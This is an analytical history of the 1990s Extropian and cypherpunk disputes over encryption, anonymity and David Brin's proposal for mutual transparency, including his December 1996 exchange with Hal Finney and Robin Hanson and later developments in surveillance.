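# Mutual Transparency or Strong Privacy: The 1990s Transhumanist Debate and Later Proposals for Universal Monitoring

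## Extropians, cypherpunks and the privacy disputes of the 1990s

In the 1990s two overlapping groups of technologists, both centred on California, argued by e-mail about who should be able to watch whom once cameras, computers and secret codes became cheap. The Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the other limits of the human body. The cypherpunks wanted to make encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, available to everyone. Most members of both groups distrusted the state, and many assumed that freedom required stronger privacy. David Brin's case for mutual transparency, in which everyone can observe everyone else, including officials and the rich, was therefore an unexpected challenge. Within a few years some of the same people were asking whether a society can safely allow such privacy at all if its members can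 build weapons of mass destruction at home.

### The Extropians

Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote the 2019 proposal for preventive policing, knew these circles from the inside. His *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits More with the first modern definition of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom writes that the Extropy Institute, which More and Morrow founded in 1992, mattered most for its email discussion list. The movement was small, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list, according to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995).

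Extropian politics leaned strongly towards libertarianism, the doctrine that the state should do very little or nothing. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, judged that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely. This was a critic's impression from personal acquaintance, and there were exceptions. Natasha Vita-More, who sat on the movement's advisory council, insisted that she was not a libertarian. Bostrom (1999) replied to her in *Re: The FAQ is completed!*, defending a line in a transhumanist FAQ that aligned Extropians with libertarians. He pointed out that the Extropians' own FAQ called them "close kin to the libertarians".

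Much of the extropians' political argument rested on the idea of spontaneous order, which More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, defined as an order that nobody designed. His examples were languages, living species and free markets. He argued against central planning on the grounds that a planner would have to collect what billions of people know. Much of that knowledge is tacit; for example, a shopkeeper who handles customers well may be unable to explain how she does it. Whatever the planner does collect is already out of date, because the economy has changed in the meantime. Prices avoid this problem because each person needs to know only the prices and her own business. Anders Sandberg, a regular on the list, remarked in 1996 that applying the idea to society seemed to produce the most postings, and More (1996), in *RE: The Extropian Principles*, agreed.

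The argument counts against a single central watcher, but it leaves open whether everyone should be able to see or nobody should. More also allowed force for one purpose, to stop people from violating others' rights to life, liberty and property. That exception seems modest when a violator can hurt only a few people at a time, but it would justify extensive surveillance if one person could kill millions and could be stopped only beforehand. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in his list of principles. In *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), he opposes dangerous concentrations of coercive power and calls for laws that bind legislators and enforcers as they bind everyone else.

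### The cypherpunks, and the people on both lists

The cypherpunks came together in 1992. Tim May (1999) writes in *Re: Cypherpunks @ssz.com* that he and Eric Hughes called the first meetings, Hugh Daniel was central to arranging the mailing list, and John Gilmore hosted it on his machine. May was a retired Intel physicist, Hughes a mathematician and Gilmore a programmer. In December 1992, the lead story in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's newsletter (EFF, 1992) was Gilmore's lawsuit against the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking agency. Judith Milhon came up with the group's name, a play on "cipher" and the science fiction genre "cyberpunk". In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May (1994) wrote that the list had about 600 subscribers and at least 50 messages a day.

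People and messages moved between the two groups. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, sent to the cypherpunks in June 1994, Wilson (1994) reported only 24 recent messages from the Extropians and teased "Tim", evidently May, that the place had gone quiet since he left. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on early versions of the encryption program PGP, posted often on both lists, and his article on protecting privacy with electronic cash appeared in the Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993). The cryptographer Wei Dai started threads among the cypherpunks from August 1994 and among the Extropians from September 1997, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*; two of his cypherpunk threads from the spring of 1997 are titled "'why privacy' revisited" and "some arguments for privacy". Robin Hanson, then at Caltech and later an economist, belonged to the Extropian side, but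 May thanked him in 1994.

It is hard to establish how far back the arguments go. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, by Giulio Prisco, quotes Finney's regret that the original Extropians list kept its archives half secret and that much of the early discussion was lost. The archive Prisco points to begins in 1996. May mentions that Hanson and the economist David Friedman wrote at length in 1992 and 1993, much of it on that list, about how to deal with extortionists and would-be assassins. The posts of December 1996 are therefore the earliest that anyone can easily read, but they may not have been the first.

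### Codes, remailers and the Clipper chip

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must share a secret key in advance, and anyone who intercepts the key can read everything. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed giving each person two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key can unlock it, and its owner never has to send that key to anyone. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman worked out a practical method, RSA, the following year. The owner picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number e. She keeps secret a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To send her a message m, the sender computes c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n. She recovers the message by computing m = cᵈ mod n.

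For example, the primes 3 and 11 give n = 33, with e = 3 and d = 7 as possible exponents. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the recipient divides 31⁷ by 33, which leaves 4 again. An eavesdropper who can split n into its primes can work out d. This is easy for 33, but no computer of the 1990s came close to factoring a product some 300 digits long. May wrote that all the computing power in the universe could not break such codes, which is true only if the key is long enough and nobody finds a much faster way to factor. The keys also work in reverse, so the owner can sign a message with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public one. This lets a writer build up a reputation under a pseudonym that nobody else can forge.

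Phil Zimmermann brought strong encryption to home computers in 1991 when he released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) for free. He compared banning encryption to requiring people to write all their letters on postcards. He also told May that Burmese rebels were using the program on laptops in the jungle.

Encryption hides the contents of an e-mail but not the names of the sender and recipient. An anonymous remailer strips the sender's address from a message before passing it on. May described two kinds. Julf Helsingius ran one in Finland without encryption, so users had to trust him and rely on Finland being out of reach of most foreign courts. The cypherpunks' own remailers, of which there were about 20 in 1994, worked in chains. The sender encrypted the message for the last remailer in the chain, then added a layer of encryption for each earlier one, ending with the first. Each operator removed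 one layer and learned only where the message had come from and where to send it next, so no operator in the middle could connect the sender to the recipient. A history that Jim Bell forwarded by e-mail credits Hughes and Finney with the first anonymous remailer, in 1992, though May names Karl Kleinpaste as the source of the Finnish design.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration, concerned that the government could lose its ability to wiretap, announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen. Officials argued that they were asking only to keep a power they already had. During the debate over a companion wiretap bill, an FBI official cited by May said that without a mandate within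 eighteen months, the cost would exceed any reasonable budget. Hanson, in *Privacy and Policy*, doubted that the police stood to lose much, since legal police wiretaps in the United States had cost only $52 million in 1993. Hardly anyone bought a Clipper telephone, and the chip was defunct by 1996. The dispute left many cypherpunks convinced that any official compromise on encryption would give the government a key.

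### Crypto-anarchy and selective disclosure

May wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988, read it aloud at the founding meeting in September 1992 and posted it to the list that November. He used the term "crypto-anarchy" for his forecast that encryption and anonymous digital money would put much of life beyond state control. Two people could sign contracts and pay each other without learning each other's legal names, relying on reputation instead of identity. Governments would lose control over taxes, trade and secrets. May acknowledged that he also expected markets in stolen documents and assassination.

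In his 1994 paper, May explained why he thought nobody could prevent it. If the state taps every line between computers but lets people keep private computers, they can encrypt their messages at home, and the taps will pick up only gibberish. A government that wants to stop private communication must therefore be able to see into nearly every line and every computer, abroad as well as at home. May took this as proof that the state would lose. The same reasoning also supports a conclusion he did not welcome, that anyone who thinks private communication is too dangerous to allow has to ask for nearly total surveillance.

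May argued that crypto-anarchy would be a good thing because governments had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and he could not imagine contract killers coming close. He also admitted that he saw little choice about it, so he preferred to look on the bright side. In his manifesto, he had predicted that another ten years would make the change "essentially unstoppable". By 1994 he was more cautious about timing. He expected no wholesale conversion for at least a few decades, and he named digital money as the weakest link.

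Hughes made a milder case in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993). "Privacy is the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world," he wrote, and he distinguished it from secrecy, which means wanting nobody to know. For example, a reader who buys a magazine with cash need not tell the clerk her name. Hughes accepted that people will talk about what they learn of one another, and he opposed using the law to silence them because he ranked free speech above privacy. His remedy was to reveal less in the first place, through anonymous payment and encryption. He did not expect governments or companies to provide these tools out of kindness, hence the slogan "Cypherpunks write code".

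In *RE: Brin on Privacy*, Brin (1996) insisted on keeping ordinary privacy but opposed what he called Strong Privacy, meaning secrecy, encryption and other ways to conceal information that others might reasonably wish to see. Hughes had used the same term approvingly three years earlier. An encrypted letter therefore counts as privacy for Hughes but as secrecy for Brin, and this difference underlies some of the later disputes.

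### Who sees the picture

A street-corner camera can illustrate three arrangements. Under mutual transparency, anyone can view its picture and can just as easily view the picture from inside the police station. In a surveillance society, only the police can view the street, and the public cannot view the police. Under strong privacy, nobody sees the picture, either because there is no camera or because the camera encrypts its recordings with a key that only the people in them hold. Mutual transparency requires the view into the police station because, with a public feed of the street alone, officials could still watch people who cannot watch them back. Clipper belongs with the police-only camera. Some proposals mixed these arrangements. *Re: Brin on privacy* (Hanson, 1996) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young Extropian who wanted complete privacy for citizens and none for governments, apart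 from secret weapons and the like.

Transhumanists had a particular reason to worry about what people might do unobserved. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if each copy takes a thousand seconds, one machine becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours. Bostrom lists the rapid creation of vast arsenals among the consequences of such a technology, though the chemist Richard Smalley denied that machines of this kind could exist. An engineered virus would not need a factory either, because it multiplies inside its victims. An atomic bomb requires uranium or plutonium and an industry to refine it, which in practice has meant a state. A weapon that copies itself requires only one working specimen and the skill to make it, and such skills tend to become easier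 to acquire. Drexler gave much of his attention to what governments might do, but the same reasoning applies to individuals. If this reasoning is right, May's body count no longer settles the dispute, because one person could kill as many people as a state.

The exchanges over these questions came in this order:

- **December 1996:** Brin, Finney and Hanson argue on the Extropians list, where Hanson (1996), in *Brin on Privacy*, takes up Finney's attack on a magazine article by Brin.
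- **1997 and 1998:** Critics ask whether a transparent society could ever come about.
- **1998 and 1999:** Cypherpunks set encryption against cameras; Finney (1998), in *Re: An Essay on Freedom, Anonymity & Financial*, discusses Brin's case on a cryptography list in August 1998.
- **March 2000:** A dispute over whether equal access to information favours the powerful, an objection that the security writer Bruce Schneier also pressed.
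- **2000 to 2006:** Surveillance comes up as a protection against mass destruction.
- **2019:** Bostrom publishes his proposal for preventive policing.
- **2019 to 2026:** Other writers answer him, some with transparency and some with privacy.

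## David Brin's case for mutual transparency

In December 1996, *Wired* magazine published an article by David Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in space physics. His book *The Transparent Society* followed in May 1998. Brin (1998) warned that surveillance technology threatens freedom most when too few people use it. In an interview republished by Broadband Breakfast, he recalled that he had just lived in London, where he saw street cameras starting to appear. He also kept getting invitations to gatherings where cypherpunks announced that secret codes would save freedom forever. Brin shared their fear of tyranny but thought they had chosen the wrong defence against it.

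### The two cities

Much of the article became the book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, which describes two cities "ten or twenty years from now". Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post, and street crime has nearly vanished from both. In one, which may be called the closed city, every camera sends its pictures to police headquarters, where officers scan them for offences and perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the other, the open city, anyone can use a wristwatch television to see the picture from any camera in town. A woman walking home late checks that nobody is lurking round the next corner. A police officer arrests a teenage shoplifter gently and by the book, because she knows that strangers are watching her.

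The open city bans cameras from some indoor places, but not from police headquarters. Any resident can watch officers booking a suspect or monitoring the street cameras in the control room. Suppose an officer uses those cameras to follow a former girlfriend, or to note who goes to a political meeting. Only his colleagues could find out in the closed city, but anyone could in the open city, which gives him a reason not to do it.

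Brin had reservations about the open city too, and wrote that he would find it hard to get used to living in either place. He left open whether convicted felons should have access to the cameras, which would let them follow a victim home, and whether a resident should be allowed to set software to pick one face out of every crowd in town. He also wondered whether people would run their own programs to warn them who was watching. Even so, he wrote that the two cities "appear to be our only options", and much of his argument depends on that claim.

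### Why hiding would fail

Brin's argument starts with the falling price of surveillance. He reported that cameras disguised as household objects, which parents bought to check on babysitters, had fallen from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. Britain already had more than 300,000 cameras sending pictures to the police. Databases were growing too. Supermarket scanners recorded what people bought, and a Swiss telephone company could locate its mobile subscribers to within a few hundred metres. Brin argued that if collecting information costs almost nothing, somebody will collect it, so the only question left is who may see it.

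Brin expected the cameras to be popular because they seemed to work. He wrote that sixty cameras in the English town of King's Lynn had cut crime in and near the areas they covered to one seventieth of its former level. Glasgow had reported a 68 percent fall. These figures may overstate the cameras' effect. The King's Lynn cameras, for instance, pointed at known trouble spots, and places chosen for an unusually bad record tend to improve anyway. But his forecast depends only on voters wanting cameras, and British polls suggested that they did.

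Brin then argues that privacy laws will bind the weak more than the strong. He liked to quote the novelist Robert Heinlein, who wrote that such laws only make the bugs smaller. A tiny camera is hard to find, so a ban works mainly on people who choose to obey it or lack the skill to evade it. The police, the rich and the technically gifted will have the devices anyway, openly or in secret. A ban therefore leads to the closed city, but with residents who believe nobody is watching them.

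Brin's claim that restrictions only drive surveillance into hiding is less secure than his point about prices. His best example came later, in *Transparent Privacy* (2004), when he told the journalist Shane Peterson that protests against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-surveillance project, had only driven the research further into secrecy. But a law can restrain officials even if nobody finds every camera. Rules on search warrants work partly because courts can refuse to hear evidence that the police obtained illegally. Dale Carrico, a critic who wrote about Brin at length in Amor Mundi's *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), found it hard to imagine Brin dismissing warrants as obsolete. Yet Brin had come close the year before, when he told Peterson that bickering over the details of warrants and wiretaps was futile.

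### Why accountability comes first

Brin's case for letting citizens watch those in power is partly historical. He held that criticism is the only remedy people have found for their own mistakes, and that leaders hate it more than anything. Since leaders will not hold themselves to account, he argued, others must be able to see what they do and object. He thought a good constitution was not enough, because nearly every new nation in Latin America copied the checks and balances of the United States and none stayed consistently free. He attributed the difference to a popular habit of suspecting authority, which journalists, lawyers and disclosure laws made effective. The comparison is weak evidence for this explanation, because the countries also differed in wealth, land ownership and much else.

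Brin also drew on economists for a more exact argument. His first chapter cites Robin Hanson, who would soon become one of his critics, in support. Hanson blames many social ills, including war, on one side knowing what the other does not. If two governments knew each other's strength and determination exactly, both could foresee roughly how a war would end and agree to those terms without fighting. Similarly, two parties who knew what the other would accept could settle instead of going to court. Brin added the economists' warning that all sides should gain access to information evenly, because a side that gets it first can exploit its lead.

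But exposure may not stop oppression. Peter McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, suggested that Brin, like most successful novelists, was too inclined to see villains plotting in secret. Large parts of the population openly supported slavery, apartheid and witch burning. Much ordinary corruption is public too. Anyone can find out that sugar producers give money to politicians who vote for import quotas, but the quotas cost each consumer too little to change his vote.

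Brin had chosen a harder case, Nazi Germany. In *Unmasked Society*, a newspaper profile from February 1997, he asked Zack Stentz which would have stymied Hitler, a Weimar law protecting his victims or early exposure of every dark secret in the Nazi party. McCluskey counted Nazi Germany among the regimes that had been open enough about some of their crimes for further exposure to make little difference. McCluskey's argument is stronger, because exposure works through people who dislike what they see and have the power to act on it. Brin's argument is therefore strong against an official who takes bribes or beats prisoners, which most voters condemn, but weak against a majority that persecutes a minority and is proud of it.

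Brin wanted people who were asked for information to demand information in return. He told Stentz that the law should let a company gather every citizen's telephone number but require it to publish the home numbers of its top fifty officers. Executives who dislike calls at dinner would then have a reason to treat other people's numbers with care.

Brin insisted that ordinary people must be visible as well, because everyone wants privacy for himself and accountability for everybody else. The FBI, for example, wanted to read encrypted messages, while federal agencies stalled when citizens asked for documents. *Akademos*, a parable from the end of his book, presents the same complaint as a wish for armour for "the good guys" and nakedness for their foes. Hanson, who had read a draft of Brin's book, thought this argument was the weakest part of the analysis. He wrote in *Transparent Society*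 (1997) that history gives much stronger reasons to worry about governments than about anyone else. Carrico wanted officials, company directors and publicly funded researchers to be more visible than everybody else.

Schneier (2008) objected in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that the same information is worth more to people who already have power. Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* by asking who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite. This is a good question about informal power, such as a rich family's, but it is less troubling for police officers and ministers, because the law already identifies them and can attach disclosure duties to their jobs.

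### Privacy as a product of freedom

Brin called privacy "a highly desirable product of liberty", but he considered accountability essential to liberty. Free citizens who can see what their officials are doing can vote themselves some privacy and notice when somebody violates it. If they have privacy rights but cannot see what officials are doing, they have to take the officials' word that those rights are respected. An Extropian who had read the manuscript and posted as The Low Golden Willow (1997) wrote in *Transparent Society* that privacy depends more on freedom than freedom does on privacy. Freedom may well depend on privacy too, since dissenters often need somewhere unobserved to plan before they can demand anything. Brin himself granted that outspoken eccentrics need privacy at least as much as reserved people do.

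Brin wanted to preserve privacy at home and in intimacy with a few people, but he thought privacy outdoors had always been an illusion. He predicted that drones the size of wasps could fly through an open window and watch someone type, and said that no law would keep them out of cities for long. If he was right, it is not obvious how privacy at home could be protected.

Brin answered that people who pry will be afraid of being caught, and he used a restaurant as an example. Diners in an open room mostly leave each other alone. If a man stares at the next table, someone may catch him, which is more embarrassing than being seen with food in one's teeth. If the law required paper screens around every table, a snoop could poke a small hole and stare as long as he liked, because the screen would hide him too. Visibility therefore protects the diners by exposing the person who intrudes, just as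 the camera in the police control room exposes the officer who misuses the system.

This deters staring better than it deters recording. McCluskey pointed out that a voyeur can sweep a camera across the whole restaurant, or a nude beach, and enjoy the pictures at home. He singles nobody out, and the only people likely to notice are doing the same thing. A wasp-sized drone poses the same problem unless its victim can find out who sent it. To deter such prying, the open city would need a reliable record of who had watched whom, not just a public camera feed.

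Brin (2013), in *Questions I am frequently asked about… (Part V)*, also relied on custom. He hoped that people would look closely at cheats and schemers but look away from everyone else, because they would want the same courtesy themselves. He took seriously the danger of oppression by millions of "judgmental Little Brothers", and wrote a chapter of the book on how transparency might go wrong. But he argued that over the previous fifty years, the public had become more tolerant of eccentric groups as it learned more about them, unless their members were cruel to others.

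McCluskey thought this partly reversed cause and effect. He argued that attitudes to sexual eccentricity had already begun to soften, which made it safer for gay people to come out. He asked in how many parts of the United States a cloned child could safely admit to being a clone. Beth Givens, who ran the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, told Stentz that two-way transparency assumes a much more tolerant society than ours. If they are right, openness is most dangerous for the people who most need tolerance. Brin himself worried about shy people. He told Peterson that they had never agreed to be on show, and that someone had to find a way for them to live in a transparent society without becoming second-class citizens.

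### Encryption and anonymity

In the book, Brin writes of a small but real cost or penalty for encryption, not a ban. This would presumably lead people to encrypt what mattered to them and leave the rest open. Damien Sullivan, the Extropian behind the Golden Willow name, told the list in November 1997 that Brin suggested a tax on encryption. McCluskey doubted that anyone could collect it, because people used dozens of mail programs written in several countries. Brin also thought that codes would protect people less than the cypherpunks hoped, since a hidden camera could record a password as its owner typed it.

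In his annotated table of contents, Brin says that encryption, anonymity and some forms of deep privacy will have uses even in a transparent society. He adds that transparency will fail to produce accountability under some conditions, and that secrecy may then be the only hope for "the little guy". This exception is large because it applies to people such as dissidents in a police state, who gain nothing by opening their files to a government that will never do the same.

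A whistleblower inside a company or a ministry is in a similar position. She has to hide from her employer to expose it, so in her case concealment serves accountability. Sullivan reported a proposal of Brin's that would suit her, a standard kind of pseudonym that would reveal its owner's identity after twenty years or so. That might protect her for the rest of her career, while knowing she would eventually be named would discourage her from making things up. It would not help someone whose enemies would still retaliate after twenty years.

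Brin opposed anonymity as the normal condition of life. He wrote of "a so-called right to skulk in shadows" and said it sheltered nearly all predators. In *Transparency battle is far from over*, Brin (2016) made the same point about the internet, where he thought abusive people behave better once their victims can follow them home. He called it silly to assume that the advantages of anonymity must disappear as well. His position lies somewhere between that of the cypherpunks, who wanted everyone to have unbreakable secrecy by default, and that of the FBI, which wanted a key for itself.

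### The forecast and the record

Brin forecast that surveillance would spread. He recommended that everyone should share in it, and he did not forecast that they would. Whether any single future was compellingly likely, he wrote, "the jury is still out". The recommendation depends partly on a judgment of value, that freedom matters more than privacy if people can have only one of them. It also depends on several claims that evidence could overturn:

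- Cameras and databases will keep getting cheaper and more common.
- Bans will fail against the powerful.
- Officials behave better when the public can watch them.
- People who can see everything will put up with harmless oddity.

Brin's "ten or twenty years," counted from 1996 or 1998, ended between 2006 and 2018. He was right about the cameras, but street crime has not come close to vanishing. MIT Technology Review's *Trying to avoid provoking privacy* (2003) cites an estimate by the criminologist Clive Norris that more than 300 cameras filmed the average Londoner every day. It also reports a forecast that the market for remote digital surveillance cameras, then $150 million a year, would grow by 40 to 50 percent annually for ten years, which would have brought it to between $4.3 billion and $8.7 billion.

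Brin's citizens used wristwatch televisions to view pictures from the city's cameras, whereas most people now carry a phone with its own camera. Brin had imagined something like this too. In 1997 he asked Stentz to picture police officers and the young men they stopped both wearing cheap cameras on their shoulders, and he predicted more convictions and less harassment of the innocent. Stentz reminded readers that a California jury had acquitted the officers who beat Rodney King, although a bystander had filmed the beating. In 2020 another bystander filmed a Minneapolis policeman killing George Floyd, and this time a jury convicted him. Both recordings were powerful evidence, but somebody still had to act on them.

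The word "sousveillance", for filming officials from below, comes from Steve Mann, a Toronto engineer who built wearable cameras. Brin has said that it describes what he called look-back accountability. Carrico thought Brin had missed a difference, since Mann meant a set of tactics for talking back to surveillance and did not imagine that everyone would end up seeing the same truth. The two ideas also differ in practice, because mutual transparency requires the police to open their cameras to the public, while sousveillance requires only that people own cameras and are allowed to use them. Sousveillance can therefore spread in a city where the police keep their cameras closed to the public, which is roughly what has happened.

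The right to film therefore matters a great deal. In his 2008 reply to Schneier, Brin claimed that American judges threw out every arrest of a citizen for recording the police. "Every time" was surely too strong, but several federal appeals courts have since recognised a right to record officers in public. People now use that right against immigration raids. Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother* (2025) reports Brin's description of people who follow Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) vans and alert others on social media. A photograph in WBUR's *ICE's deployment of tech tools should be a wake-up call* (2026) shows observers still filming federal agents in Minneapolis in February 2026.

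Many of the officers have responded by covering their faces. A recording of a masked man shows what he did but not who he is, so nobody can hold him accountable. Brin had told Stentz that freedom's one prerequisite is that common people can deny masks to the powerful, and by that standard the masks are a serious defeat. In the Los Angeles Times' *The secret police are everywhere. Do they really need the masks?* (2025), Stanford law professor David Sklansky said that secrecy by the authorities should be the exception, and that accountability does not necessarily require a name or a face. A number on the uniform might be enough if somebody outside the agency could trace it.

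Access to official footage has changed least. Police forces generally keep the footage from their street cameras and body cameras. Residents who want to see it usually have to make a formal request, which the police can delay or refuse. Brin described the same stalling over requests for government documents in 1998. No large city lets its residents watch the police control room, which was the defining feature of Brin's open city.

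The public has found national surveillance even harder to watch. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's illegal leak of documents revealed PRISM, a government program that tapped electronic communications. The economist Arnold Kling went back to Brin's book and wrote for Econlib that in a transparent society people would know how agencies used such information and could punish them for abusing it. Brin had already proposed a more modest remedy in 2004, when he told Peterson that the inspectors inside federal agencies should report to an independent inspector general of the United States rather than to the heads of those agencies. This may be more realistic for spies, whose work can hardly be shown to everyone, but the public would again be trusting one set of officials to watch another.

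The world of 2026 matches neither of Brin's cities. The state keeps its surveillance private, as in the closed city, but millions of people film whatever they can see from the street. This weakens his claim that there were only two options, but supports his view that citizens would gain more by watching the police than by trying to stop police surveillance.

### Terrorism and weapons of mass destruction

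On page 206 of the book, reproduced on *David Brin's transparency page*, Brin asks readers to suppose that bombers had toppled both towers of the World Trade Center and killed tens of thousands. He was thinking of the men who had bombed the building in 1993. He then asks readers to imagine "nuclear or bio-plague terrorists" devastating a city. In this scenario, the FBI produces evidence, real or exaggerated, that it could have prevented the disaster if it had been able to read the conspirators' coded messages, and then petitions for new powers.

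After September 2001 some readers found the passage creepy. In it, Brin predicts a political reaction, in which a frightened public would give the police whatever they asked for and people who had relied on encryption to protect their freedom would be poorly placed to resist. He does not suggest that universal monitoring would have stopped the attack. Sullivan concluded in 1997 that it is wise to compromise with public concerns before someone blows up a city.

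Other people supplied that argument. Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a group concerned with molecular nanotechnology, reviewed the book for *Reason* in "Nowhere to Hide?". She credits Brin with the warning that one major incident could change American attitudes to privacy overnight. Citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had used sarin nerve gas, she adds that chemical and biological weapons are smaller, cheaper and easier to hide than older ones. Aircraft could once look for weapons factories from above, but now a start-up in a neighbour's garage could be making weapons, so society would have to watch more places. This appears to be her own extension of Brin's argument. When Hal Finney discussed Brin in August 1998, he too credited someone else, the novelist Jim Halperin, with the idea that only perfect exposure could keep terrorists from misusing advanced technology.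 Halperin's characters have an infallible lie detector.

Brin told Shane Peterson in 2004 that a society needs both anticipation and resilience to deal with terrorism. He thought professionals should try to foresee attacks, and he was happy for them to have better tools as long as the public supervised them. But he said that anticipation eventually fails, and that ordinary people must then be able to cope by themselves. He claimed that private individuals using everyday technology took every effective measure on 11 September 2001. He also rejected the idea that people must trade freedom for safety, although he admitted he could not prove that they would never face such a choice.

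Resilience makes sense against attacks that a country can survive. It is much less comforting if a single failure could kill most of the population, and Brin did not say what should happen then. The open city's usual protection would not help much either, because it relies on the fear of being caught. That fear stops an officer from misusing a camera or a diner from staring, but the hijackers of 2001 expected to be dead before anyone could hold them to account.

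## The December 1996 exchange between Brin, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson

Hal Finney attacked Brin's *Wired* article on the Extropians list on 5 December 1996, in a thread about Greenpeace. Finney wrote that Brin was now "seriously proposing that privacy is evil" and wanted to restructure society to prevent it. The two men had exchanged letters on the subject in 1994, and neither had persuaded the other. Brin had written a novel, *Earth*, about a society that treats privacy as bad, and Finney wondered whether Brin had imagined that society in so much detail that he was starting to adopt its customs.

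Four days later Robin Hanson copied Finney's remarks into a new thread, "Brin on Privacy". Brin answered within two hours. Half a dozen other members joined in, and the argument went on until at least 20 December.

### Did Brin want to ban encryption?

Brin called Finney's description the opposite of what he believed, and objected that mature opponents take the trouble to paraphrase each other accurately. Finney tried to do so that evening. He did not have permission to quote the draft of the book that Brin had once shown him, so he summarised two passages. In one, Brin warned that people who tried to preserve privacy would lose freedom. The other concerned the Clipper chip, the government's plan to hold a key to every encrypted telephone. Brin offered a "Third Option", under which the government would have no monopoly on eavesdropping, but the law would forbid individuals and companies to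 send scrambled messages, meaning any that the average person could not read. Finney added that Brin discussed whether such a rule was practical, but not whether it was right.

Brin flatly denied having written the first passage. He was much vaguer about the second, saying that he was resigned to a brief "age of fog" on the internet and that the near-unanimity of the other side had provoked him "to offer a 3rd choice. So?" On 16 December, replying to John K. Clark, a list member who defended crypto-anarchy, Brin wrote for the first time that he had never said he would ban encryption.

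The evidence about the draft is a hostile reader's summary. Both men's statements can be true if Brin described a ban as a possibility that everyone else had overlooked, without recommending that Congress enact it. Finney would then have been roughly right about what the draft contained but wrong about what Brin wanted. He still had good reason to be alarmed, because a writer who calls a ban hard to enforce but never calls it wrong seems to have no objection in principle. Later readers of the manuscript also disagreed about it. In November 1997 Hanson wrote that Brin was "against crypto for you and me", while Damien Sullivan, who reported the proposed tax, told the same thread that Brin did not advocate a ban.

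Brin denied the first passage, but he accepted that efforts to preserve privacy could cost people their freedom if they were really efforts at "paranoic secrecy". This exception weakens his denial because it covered most of what Finney wanted to protect. Finney regarded encrypting his e-mail as an ordinary way to keep it private. The subtitle of Brin's book asks whether technology will force people to choose between privacy and freedom, which is close to the choice he accused Finney of inventing. Brin answers in the book that people who insist on openness can also keep some privacy.

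Finney objected to Brin's advocacy, because a ban would take away his own freedom to encrypt. He did not mind Brin's forecasts, since time would show whether privacy was possible. Brin replied that the cypherpunks advocated things too, which was true but did not answer Finney's objection, because someone who gives away encryption software forces nobody to use it.

Three days later Brin gave a better answer. He argued that one person's freedom usually adds to everyone else's, but one person's privacy may prevent another from finding out about a scheme against him. He listed five dangerous centres of power: governments, rich families, criminals, religions and the technical elite. All five could use the cypherpunks' tools, but Finney talked only about governments. If Brin is right, encryption harms people who never chose it. That is a reason to take the harm into account, but it falls well short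 of showing that a ban would do more good than harm.

### Why some choices are fixed and others open

Hanson had begun the thread by defending Brin. He agreed that a huge loss of privacy was coming, and thought that anyone who expected encryption to bring a golden age of privacy had missed the larger trend. But he noticed that Brin treated it as inevitable that cameras would film people in public and that databases would record their habits and histories, while treating it as a matter of choice whether the public would know about the watching, whether police stations would have cameras, and whether many indoor places would ban them. Hanson asked why the first developments were fixed and the others open, and wrote that without an answer it was hard to take the analysis very seriously.

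Brin replied that he had read the question several times and still found it opaque, but he tried to answer it. He argued that ordinary people would live in glass houses whatever happened, because the powerful had better technology. But the powerful also had a "window of opportunity" in which they might manage to block scrutiny of themselves, and Brin wanted to stop them. He did not insist that these were the only choices.

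Half an hour later Hanson put the question again by reversing Brin's assumptions. A table that the economist Arnold Kling adapted from Brin for Econlib in 2013 makes the point easier to follow:

| | Government uses surveillance technology | Government lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens use surveillance technology** | Transparent society | Unstable government |
| **Citizens lack it** | Oppression | Privacy utopia |

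Brin assumed that the government would have the technology, which ruled out the right-hand column and left a choice between a transparent society and oppression. Almost everyone would choose the first. Hanson asked him to suppose instead that citizens could never watch the government but could decide whether it watched them. That ruled out the top row and left a choice between oppression and privacy, and anyone would choose privacy. Brin's conclusion therefore depended on whether people could change how much they watched the government or how much it watched them. Hanson wrote that he was "not saying you're wrong - just undefended", and offered to join Brin's crusade if Brin could defend it.

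This time Brin understood, and agreed that he was making a basic assumption, which he thought history supported. He wrote that the United States government knew more about its people than any government ever had, and that no large population had ever been as free. Whenever officials had asked for more information, he argued, citizens had demanded more openness in return. If citizens really could not watch the government, having PGP would not matter "an iota", because armed men could break down their doors.

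Hanson pointed out that a link between freedom and open government may show that open government is desirable, but not that people can get it or that they cannot get privacy. He also thought "not an iota" was an exaggeration. Authoritarian governments differ greatly in how badly they treat people, and one that has to spend more to crush each opponent will probably crush fewer. Large conspiracies can also be discovered even if the conspirators use encryption.

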